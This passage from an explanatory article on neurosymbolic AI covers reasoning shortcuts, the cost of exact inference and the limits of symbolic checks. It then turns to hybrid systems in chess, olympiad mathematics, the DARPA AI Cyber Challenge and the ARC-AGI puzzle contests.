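| MAC, a neural network | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD, a neural network with learned modules | 99.1% | 54.2% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the savings to using a fixed program for the reasoning, so the networks only have to learn what the words mean and how to translate questions. The savings might instead come from the Concept Learner's use of separate objects rather than whole pictures. To test this, they gave the other two systems object descriptions, and both did worse than before. That makes this second explanation less likely, although those systems may not have been suited to such input.

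The savings don't account for some of the preparation. The object detector had already trained on 4,000 generated images with every object's position marked, and people had designed the program's instructions specifically for these questions. In a test on larger scenes and longer questions, the Concept Learner stayed near 99% accuracy while its rivals fell to between 91% and 95%. But its question translator had already trained on the full range of questions, so the result is better evidence of how it handles larger scenes than of how it handles longer questions.

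On real photographs, the Concept Learner only matched ordinary networks. This is a common weakness of the research. In a 2025 survey also called *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro found that researchers often test new methods on artificial tasks tailored to those methods, which the three consider unsuitable for comparisons. The Concept Learner is good evidence that supplying the right structure saves data, but much weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody can write down the structure.

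### The symbolic part need not be differentiable

Neural networks learn by following slopes, but the symbolic part does not need to have slopes, or in mathematical terms be differentiable. Marra and colleagues list the common assumption that it must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. Training only needs a signal that shows how the network's outputs should change, and there are several ways to get one.

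DeepProbLog calculates how the probability of the correct sum changes with the probability of each digit, then uses this to train the network in the ordinary way. It therefore doesn't need a slope for the rule of addition, whose result jumps from one whole number to the next. Another method, EM-NeSy, can use any reasoning program to calculate how probable each symbol is given the answer, and uses the results as training labels. In the example with a sum of 4, both images would get the label 2.

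Abductive learning uses the single most plausible correction. It takes the network's best guess, here 1 and 2, and looks for the closest pair of digits that adds up to 4. Both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 require one change, so the choice depends on how the designers measure closeness. With a bad measure, the network would train on wrong labels.

The training program can also treat the solver as a black box, calling it again with slightly altered inputs and using the differences between its answers as a substitute for the slope. Training with rewards of 1 and 0 does not require even this substitute, and AlphaGo's developers never calculated a slope through its search. Both methods may slow down learning or mislead it, since a substitute slope or a bare reward carries less information than an exact slope.

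### Reasoning shortcuts

A system can follow all its rules and give the right answers while getting the meaning of its symbols wrong, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The main example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) is a car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training signal is only whether stopping was correct. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the right decision every time, so training never corrects it.

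The error matters when someone reuses the network. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If it used the same network with its own rules, it would drive on when there are people in the road. The explanations are also wrong, because the system would justify stopping for a pedestrian by citing a red light that isn't there.

More data would not help, since the correct and the faulty network make the same decision on every possible picture. The failure is possible when the rules and the training answers allow a second interpretation. Marra and colleagues give an extreme case in which the system gets three images of digits and must make the first two digits add up to the third, without being told any of the sums. A network that reads every image as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

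Ordinary digit addition is safe if the training data cover all the combinations and the same network reads each image separately. Pairs of equal digits then fix the meaning of every digit. For example, two 3s must give 6, and 3 is the only digit that gives 6 when added to itself, so the network must read a 3 as 3. The same argument applies to the other digits. The task is unsafe if the network receives both images together, because it could swap the two digits and still get every sum right. It is also unsafe with too few examples. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6.

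The logical operation exclusive or gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It has a shortcut even with complete data, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer every time.

Several remedies exist, but each has limits:

- **Labelling the symbols.** People can mark the pedestrians and red lights in some of the training pictures. This is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive, and it gives up part of the advantage of learning from final answers alone.
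- **Using a pretrained model to label them.** This is cheaper, but the network inherits the pretrained model's mistakes.
- **Adding rules or tasks.** If the training data included the ambulance's decisions, confusing pedestrians with red lights would lead to wrong answers and penalties. But designers have to find a task that separates the two meanings, and more rules do not guarantee that only one interpretation remains.
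- **Restricting the network.** Making it read each digit separately removes the swapping shortcut, but many real scenes don't divide so neatly.
- **Letting users correct the symbols.** A person who notices the phantom red light can fix it, provided the symbols are ones that people understand.

Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to remedy shortcuts effectively without much labelling. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only need accurate decisions that comply with the rules. But shortcuts undermine two of the other advantages that researchers claim for neurosymbolic systems, understandable reasoning and reusable parts.

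### The cost of exact answers

Adding up the probabilities of all cases was easy with four cases, but two images with ten possible digits each give 100, and twenty images give 10²⁰. For addition, a program can avoid listing every case by working column by column and keeping track of only the carry. Many other sets of rules can't be split up this way.

Overlapping explanations make the problem harder. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary, with probability 0.1, or an earthquake, with probability 0.2. Adding the two gives 0.3, but this counts twice the case where both happen, so the correct probability is 0.28. The number of overlaps can double with each explanation added.

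In general, exact probabilistic inference is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Even finding one solution, as a SAT solver does, can take very long in the worst case, and no known method counts all the solutions quickly for every formula.

DeepProbLog reduces the work by translating the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the formula. On the sorting task, DeepProbLog took 11 seconds to reach perfect accuracy when it trained on lists of two numbers, and 245 seconds with lists of six.

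Most faster methods give up some exactness. A program can estimate the sum from a random sample of cases, train a second neural network to predict the result of the inference, or calculate upper and lower limits for the probability and stop when they are close enough. Graphics processors evaluate circuits faster but don't stop them from growing.

A different approach skips cases that can't affect the answer. To find the probability that two digits add up to 3, a program can drop every case in which the first digit is 5 without looking at the second. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) shows how to apply this search to DeepProbLog programs. The search keeps the answer exact, but it saves time only if the rules decide many cases early.

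The worst case is also a poor predictor of how hard a particular problem will be. Marra and colleagues point to protein design, where approximate training has handled samples of several thousand interacting amino acids. Whether a neurosymbolic system is computationally feasible therefore depends on the structure of the rules and on how exact the answer has to be.

### What a symbolic check can guarantee

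Rules can affect a neural network in two ways. Designers can penalize the network during training for breaking them, which makes violations rarer but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rules on new inputs. Or they can keep the rules in place while the system runs, so that a program checks each output and repairs or rejects those that break a rule. The second way is slower, but it can rule out certain outputs. For example, a DeepProbLog program gives a probability of exactly 0 to any answer that contradicts its rules.

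The same idea can protect a robot. A program called a shield can block any action that the rules forbid, including during training, when trial and error would otherwise be dangerous. Looking further ahead takes more computation because the shield must check many more possible sequences of events.

Such a guarantee applies only to the symbols, which may not match the world. Suppose engineers prove that a car stops whenever its network detects a pedestrian. If the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the proof is still correct, but the car fails to stop for that one. A reasoning shortcut causes the same problem, because a proof about the symbol for pedestrians doesn't guarantee that the car stops for them if the symbol means something else. Engineers can include the network's error rate and prove a weaker statement about probabilities, but that statement depends on the error rate staying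 the same in fog or in another country.

The rule itself may also be wrong or incomplete. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return its numbers in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and the checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

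A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, since a theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. But for a rule such as "drive safely", writing the specification may be the hardest part.

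## Competitions in chess, mathematics and software repair

The clearest test of a hybrid system is to remove its symbolic part and measure how much worse it performs. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish did this with one part of their program over hundreds of thousands of games. Nobody has run such a controlled experiment in a mathematics or software repair contest. But rival teams in the same contests have combined neural and symbolic parts in very different ways, and some have dropped a symbolic part from one year to the next.

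### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish chooses its moves by alpha-beta search. It goes through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each sequence in units of roughly one pawn, and assumes that both players will choose their best moves.

The method saves time by skipping moves that can't change Stockfish's choice. Suppose Stockfish has examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves it 0.3 ahead. The first reply it tries to move B leaves it 0.5 behind. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −0.5, and Stockfish drops B without examining the other replies.

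With 35 legal moves in each position, a search of four moves by each side ends in 35⁸ positions, about 2.3 trillion. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta search would need to score only about 3 million of them and would give the same answer. Real engines come fairly close by trying promising moves first. They also skip some moves that merely look bad, at a small risk of missing a good move.

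Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand, using chess concepts such as king safety, and tuned in test games. In August 2020, its developers added a small neural network, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which programmers had first used for shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network runs well on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

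The inputs of the network's first layer represent particular pieces on particular squares, and each input has its own list of weights. The layer adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program doesn't need to add up thirty lists again. It only calculates

h_new = h_old − w(knight, g1) + w(knight, f3)

where h is the running total and w the list of weights for a piece on a square. The layers after this one are small, so the rest of the calculation is quick too.

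In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points. With more time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points. The network was slower than the formula, and Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined only about half as many positions per second. It still played better because it evaluated each position more accurately.

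### Removing the handwritten formula

At first Stockfish kept both ways of scoring positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a patch from August 2020 used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the formula for the rest. This made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo points. In a lopsided position a crude score is usually good enough, so speed matters more.

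The developers removed the formula in the summer of 2023. By then an engine using only the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than one using the network, according to the project's documentation, which *SF wiki exploration* quotes. At that gap, the engine with the network scores about 81% in a match between them. The formula still added a little strength to the combined engine. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces the developers' note on three tests of 100,000 games each, in which removing the code weakened the engine by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo points. In the first test, the version without the formula won 24,916 games and lost 25,592.

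According to the note, removing the handwritten formula might lead developers to build a faster, less accurate network for certain positions. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, added such a network, smaller than the main one, which took over the formula's last job of evaluating easily decided positions. Stockfish 19 dropped the smaller network because the engine played better in some positions without it, and the main network now evaluates the easily decided positions too.

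However, the handwritten formula that Stockfish removed in 2023 had helped to train the networks that replaced it. The first networks were trained on the scores that Stockfish's search, using the formula, gave to millions of positions. They learned to estimate, without searching, the scores that the formula and several moves of search had produced together.

### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, another free engine, relies more on its neural network than Stockfish does. It uses the same kind of guided search as AlphaGo, with a much larger network than Stockfish's, and examines far fewer positions. Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18.

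Stockfish has usually won its matches against Leela. The release notes for Stockfish 16 list victories in season 24 of the Top Chess Engine Championship and in several other tournaments, and Leela was the opponent in most of the finals. The notes for Stockfish 19 report that it still consistently takes first place. Stockfish's own developers wrote these notes, but tournament results are public and easy to check.

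Stockfish's match wins over Leela suggest that a small network with a very fast search beats a large network with a slower one, at least on the hardware that tournaments provide. They don't show that symbolic methods beat neural ones, because both engines combine a neural network with a search program, in different proportions, and Stockfish now depends on Leela for its training. The two teams began working together before Stockfish 14. For Stockfish 19, the developers had a strong Leela network rescore the hundreds of billions of positions from which Stockfish's network learned.

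A contest with strict hardware limits had a similar result. In late 2024, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and Google announced the Efficient Chess AI Challenge on Kaggle to encourage programs that play well without powerful computers. Each entry had to fit into a 64 kB compressed file and run in 5 MB of memory. The winner was a conventional search engine with a neural network of about 20 kB, enough for about 20,000 one-byte weights. Even a network this small was worth including, although a handwritten formula takes up little space and runs fast.

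Search is the symbolic part that chess engines have kept. A network trained in 2024 on Stockfish's judgements reached grandmaster level in fast online games without search, by rating each legal move once and playing the highest-rated one, but it was still clearly weaker than Stockfish. Developers could remove the symbolic part that held human chess knowledge with almost no loss of playing strength, but removing search still makes an engine much weaker.

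### The 2024 mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants must write full proofs, and each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

In 2024 two hybrid systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, one point below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. A simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, looks like this in Lean:

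```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha      -- a = m + m
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb      -- b = n + n
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩   -- so a + b = (m + n) + (m + n)
```

The first two lines state the theorem and the rest prove it. If the last line had m − n instead of m + n, Lean would reject the proof. `omega` calls a built-in procedure that settles simple arithmetic with whole numbers, so the person or program writing the proof can leave out those steps.

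AlphaGeometry 2's symbolic engine applies fixed rules to derive everything it can from a diagram. If this doesn't complete the proof, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, the model might suggest marking the midpoint of the base. This splits the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, and the engine can finish the proof.

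AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Google DeepMind (2024) also reports two advantages the systems had over the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and although the systems solved one problem within minutes, they took up to three days on others.

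### Full marks in ordinary language

A year later Google DeepMind entered a version of its LLM Gemini, which read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit and scored 35, a gold-medal result. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Gemini explored several solutions at once and combined them before answering. Its developers had trained it on examples of multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and had given it a collection of good solutions and general tips. Olympiad officials graded Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, but did not examine how the system worked. OpenAI had former medallists grade its own model's proofs, which also scored 35.

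In 2026 several AI systems achieved full marks at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems, even though it was the lightest model in its family. Huawei's competition system also scored the full 42 points. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers by a deadline. According to RedNote's statement, quoted in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), the rules forbade any human help and the organisers graded the solutions. Only seven of the 666 students had a perfect score.

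According to Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, Huawei's entry combined a language model with a formal representation of each problem, and it could call programs for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures. This makes it neurosymbolic in the broad sense.

AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, also reportedly scored 42 points, with formal proofs checked by the proof checker Lean. The score comes from Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the problems to AxiomProver and to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four. His report carries less weight than official grading, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but for AxiomProver, Lean does most of the checking that a grader would do.

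| Year | System | Score | Working language | Symbolic part in use | Who or what checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | formal, after translation by people | proof checker, geometry engine | proof checker, geometry engine, then olympiad graders |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | ordinary | none reported | olympiad graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | ordinary | none | former medallists |
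| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | ordinary | none reported | olympiad graders |
| 2026 | Huawei's agent | 42 | ordinary and formal | symbolic calculation, geometry tools | olympiad graders |
| 2026 | AxiomProver | 42 | Lean | proof checker | proof checker |

When Google DeepMind stopped using the proof checker and the geometry engine, its score rose by seven points, the problems no longer had to be translated by hand, and computing time fell from days to hours. This shows that a system can win a gold medal without these symbolic parts. It is unclear whether removing them raised the score, because the problems, the language model and its training changed at the same time.

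Some separate evidence suggests that formal proof makes mathematics harder for LLMs. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *LEAP* that LLMs reason well about mathematics in ordinary language but struggle to write proofs in Lean. When they put general-purpose models inside an agent framework, a program that organises the models' attempts, the models achieved state-of-the-art results in formal theorem proving. This suggests that the models had more trouble expressing proofs formally than finding them.

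The extra length of formal proofs is also a burden. AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, in Lean. In a commentary on these solutions, Axiom Math (2026) describes a Lean proof of 2,054 lines that took 518 minutes to generate, although the argument was clear in ordinary language. The company also concluded that a special geometry engine, one of the two symbolic parts from 2024, is not essential even within the formal approach.

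### Code instead of proofs

A code interpreter can help a great deal in contests that grade only the final answer. The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, another Kaggle competition, uses problems with whole-number answers and limits the hardware that entries can use. A team from NVIDIA won its second round in 2025 by solving 34 of 50 problems. Its model could write and run Python while solving a problem. The team had the model attempt each problem several times and then chose among the answers.

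If a problem asks how many numbers below a million have some property, a short program can test them all. This gives the right number without explaining it, so it would earn few marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to prove their answers. The hardware limit probably also made the interpreter more valuable, because it forced the team to use a fairly small model, which is more likely to make mistakes in a long calculation.

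The contest did not test the winning model without Python, so its result doesn't show how many of the 34 solutions depended on running code.

### What proof checking is for now

Expert graders read every olympiad solution, so dropping the proof checker moved the checking from a program to people, who need only judge six short proofs. Research problems have no answer key, however, and a referee can take months to check a single result.

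In October 2026 OpenAI published a broad range of new results from an internal model and included Lean versions of many of the proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it will add more formal versions as it obtains them, so a formal proof was not a condition for publication. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. When proofs take so little computing to produce, the time people need to read them becomes the bottleneck, which a proof checker relieves.

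A researcher enters a problem in ordinary language, and AxiomProver translates it into Lean and develops a proof. A separate program then checks every step. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), five leading journals had accepted human-written articles containing proofs from AxiomProver by May 2026.

Axiom Math's *Selected publications* shows several uses of the checker, including finding mistakes in human work. While translating a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem into Lean, the company's engineers found counterexamples to a statement the proof relied on. The theorem is part of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the algebra of symmetry. Other proofs of the theorem remain valid, so the error did not undermine the classification. The company's mathematicians wrote a different argument and checked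 it in Lean.

In other cases AxiomProver also contributed to the discovery. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The mathematician Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of numbers get there quickly. When asked to formalise and improve this result, AxiomProver worked out a sharper version by itself and proved it in Lean.

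Lean can accept a proof that depends on theorems it has not checked. Axiom Math notes that several of its 2026 results assume theorems from the literature that nobody has yet translated into Lean. Readers of these proofs no longer have to check the new argument, but they still have to trust that the assumed theorems are correct.

### Software repair in the AI Cyber Challenge

Everyday code has no equivalent of Lean, so checks on software repairs are weaker. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which fully automatic systems had to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software. Its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, predated LLMs and used simplified programs in an artificial environment. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report of the AI Cyber Challenge's winning team,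 systems in the earlier contest used techniques such as fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs and records those that make it fail.

In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects. Systems earned points for an input that proved a flaw existed, more for a repair that fixed it without breaking anything, and others for matching and judging reports. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

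The finalists divided the work along similar lines. Conventional tools ran the software, detected failures and tested repairs. LLMs read the code, suggested where a flaw might be, wrote inputs in formats that random changes rarely produce, and wrote the repairs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven systems and found that the teams differed mainly in how much they left to the LLMs.

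| Team | Final score | Points for proving flaws | Points for repairs | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | many independent fuzzers and LLM agents side by side |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | fixed workflows, with LLMs where ordinary tools fall short |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | LLM agents direct most of the work |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | basic fuzzing and 23 separate LLM strategies |
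| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | the widest range of techniques, in 53 components |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | fuzzing finds the flaws, LLMs assist |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | fuzzing, with several LLMs for analysis and repairs |

The top three teams won 4 million, 3 million and 1.5 million dollars. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about 152 dollars per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%.

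The ranking is poor evidence about which mixture of methods is best, because reliability decided much of it. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until their systems largely stopped scoring partway through, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug, the team that relied most on conventional fuzzing, came second in proving flaws but lost most of its points for repairs because of a programming error.

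### What the LLMs and the conventional tools contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested some components separately, without the load of running a whole system. Ordinary fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of this to the LLMs. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was given the recent code changes to examine, so the LLM had only a short passage to read.

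For repairs, Zhang and colleagues gave two LLM agents an input that triggered each flaw. A simple agent repaired 31 flaws and Claude Code repaired 33. The researchers estimate that a system that used only fuzzing and such an agent, but ran reliably, would have finished in the top three.

No finalist did without conventional tools altogether. Theori came closest for some of its repairs, writing them from the code alone without first finding an input that triggered the flaw. Three of these were correct, which Team Atlanta called a remarkable demonstration of how well LLMs understand code. But Theori paid for its aggressive strategy. The organisers multiplied a team's points on each project by

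1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was right half the time lost 6% of its points on that project, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Theori lost 16.3 points in this way and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so the penalty cost it second place. Skipping the triggering input was probably only part of the reason. Most of Theori's wrong repairs came in bursts on one or two projects, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system submitted many versions without removing duplicates.

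Team Atlanta chose to submit a repair only when it had a triggering input to test it on. Its members argue that running many LLM agents in parallel works only if there is a way to tell which of their answers are right. They also had to adapt conventional tools extensively, because the existing versions could not handle such large programs.

Experts found that many repairs were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check, including 20 of 53 by Claude Code and 26 of 57 by the simple agent. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by adding a fixed limit to a loop that should never have run forever. Others changed the software's behavior in ways that its tests did not cover. The more careful finalists, which tested each repair against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the repaired program again, or had an LLM review the result, had 16% to 21% wrong repairs.

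These tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Current models are much better at programming, so LLMs could probably now find and repair a larger share of flaws without conventional tools. Even in 2025, they sometimes repaired flaws without an input that triggered them. One project had five nearly identical flaws in a single long function, and three teams' systems repaired some that they had never triggered, because the LLM's repair covered every place where the pattern occurred.

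Seven Java flaws that neither the finalists' systems nor the two test agents repaired give a rough idea of what happens when conventional tools supply little information. Four of them were infinite loops. A crash usually produces a report that points to the line where the program failed, but a program that hangs produces almost no such information. The LLM agents relied on these reports to locate faults, and most did not find the loops by reading the code.

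## Competitions on ARC abstract puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI), a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples, so programmers can't build the rules in beforehand as they can for a chess engine. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly contests on the puzzles.

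### A small puzzle

A task consists of two to six pairs of coloured grids and a test grid whose partner is missing. In this invented example, the numbers stand for colours and the dots for black cells.

```
Example 1                   Example 2                   Test
input       output          input       output          input       output
3 . . . .   3 . . . .       4 . 1 . .   4 . . . .       6 . . . .      ?
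. . 1 1 .   . . . . .       . . 1 . .   . . . . .       . 1 1 1 .
. . 1 . .   . . 3 3 .       . . . . .   . . 4 . .       . . . . .
. . . . .   . . 3 . .       . . . . .   . . 4 . .       . . . . .
```

The shape drops to the bottom of the grid and takes the colour of the corner cell, so the answer has three 6s in the bottom row and the original 6 in the corner. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. A solver has two attempts at each test grid, and every cell must be right. Tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, usually combine two or more rules, and people take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

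Knoop and Chollet (2024) explain in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough practice material, so its skill is little evidence of how it would handle something new. Chollet compares skill to a road network and intelligence to a company that builds roads. The puzzles therefore assume only ideas that people pick up in childhood, such as counting and simple geometry, and the organisers keep secret the tasks that decide the results.

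### Chollet's proposal

Chollet argued in 2024 that deep learning alone would not solve these puzzles. In his view, neural networks are good at judging similarity, which gives them perception and a kind of intuition, but bad at exact, step-by-step operations. His evidence was that the LLMs of the time could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for shifts common in online examples.

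Program synthesis has the opposite strengths. A program found from two examples applies exactly to any further input, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A library of 100 basic operations allows 10 billion five-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice at each step to the five most plausible operations, only 3,125 would remain. Chollet compares this to a chess player who uses intuition to choose a few lines of play to calculate.

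He suggested two ways of combining the methods. A network could turn the grid into objects for a search program to work with, or it could guide the search, much as AlphaGo's policy network does. He expected someone to solve ARC-AGI within a few years with a system built directly on these ideas.

### Searching for a program

Researchers call the search for a program that reproduces the examples *induction*. This Python program solves the puzzle above:

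```
def solve(grid):
    colour = grid[0][0]
    shape = [(r, c) for r, row in enumerate(grid)
                    for c, cell in enumerate(row) if cell == 1]
    drop = len(grid) - 1 - max(r for r, c in shape)
    out = [[0] * len(row) for row in grid]
    out[0][0] = colour
    for r, c in shape:
        out[r + drop][c] = colour
    return out
```

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' report on the newest version. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had the LLM GPT-4o write 2,048 Python programs for each task, kept those that reproduced the examples, and reached 43%. Accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs, and Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task.

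A program can reproduce the examples and still be wrong. Both shapes in the examples above are two cells high, so a program that moves the top of the shape to the third row reproduces both outputs. On the test grid, that program would put the three 6s one row too high.

### Predicting the grid directly

The other route is *transduction*, in which a neural network outputs the answer grid without writing down a rule. Two to six examples are far too few to train a network in the ordinary way, so entrants first train it on many other puzzles and then train it again on each test task. This second stage, test-time training, has roughly these steps:

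1. Make many variants of the task's examples by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. After a quarter turn, the shape in the puzzle above moves sideways instead of falling, but it does so in every example, so the variant is still a valid puzzle.
2. Hide the output of one example, let the network predict it from the others, and adjust the weights. Repeat this for the other examples and variants.
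3. Predict the answer for several variants of the test grid, undo the rotations and colour swaps, and choose the answer that comes up most often.

*Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that voting over variants multiplied a network's accuracy on hidden tasks by 2.6, and that training on each task's examples multiplied it by a further 3. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* takes this approach to an extreme by using no large pretrained model. Its small network learned from scratch in an hour and a half and solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2.

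### Do the routes solve different tasks?

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, researchers noticed as soon as direct prediction began to work, in late 2023, that it and program search solved significantly different sets of tasks. Li and colleagues later studied this in detail in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They trained a program writer and a direct predictor on the same generated puzzles, so different training data can't explain why the two succeeded on different tasks.

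The organisers put the best single entries of either kind at around 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and concluded that only entries combining both kinds could compete for the top score. The best score in the 2024 contest was 55.5%. If two methods each solve 40% of the tasks, together they can solve 40% if they solve the same tasks and 64% if their successes are independent, so a score in the fifties is plausible for a pair that partly overlaps. Blends of gradient-boosted trees and neural networks work for the same reason.

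The prize-winning entry that year complicates this conclusion. The ARChitects scored 53.5%, and the organisers list their system among the combinations. But *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a system that trained an LLM on each task, sampled candidate grids, and ranked them by the probability the LLM assigned them in several rotated or reflected views. None of these steps searches for a program, so direct prediction may have been able to score well above 40% on its own.

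### The 2025 contest

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, from which the designers had removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve. Each entry had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden tasks. Half were semi-private tasks used for leaderboard scores, and the other half were private tasks used to decide the contest. A team that reached 85% would win the $700,000 Grand Prize.

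None of the 1,455 teams came close to the target score. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with a score of 24.03%. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a network that starts from a blanked-out grid and fills in the cells over several passes.

NVIDIA explains that long LLM reasoning and tool use were too slow for the time limit, so the team did the hard reasoning in advance. They used large LLMs to generate puzzles in stages, then trained a network with 4 billion weights on 3.26 million variants of these and other puzzles. During the contest, the network only had to recognise patterns and adapt to each task by test-time training. The team also added a version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million weights that improves its answer over repeated passes. By itself, this model solves about 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

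NVARC's system used no symbolic component to solve puzzles, although some of its training puzzles came from hand-written generator programs. Entrants who had an LLM write programs did much worse that year. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of such work by Trelis, which ended at 1.67% on the semi-private tasks, or two tasks out of 120.

### AlexNot and its real gain

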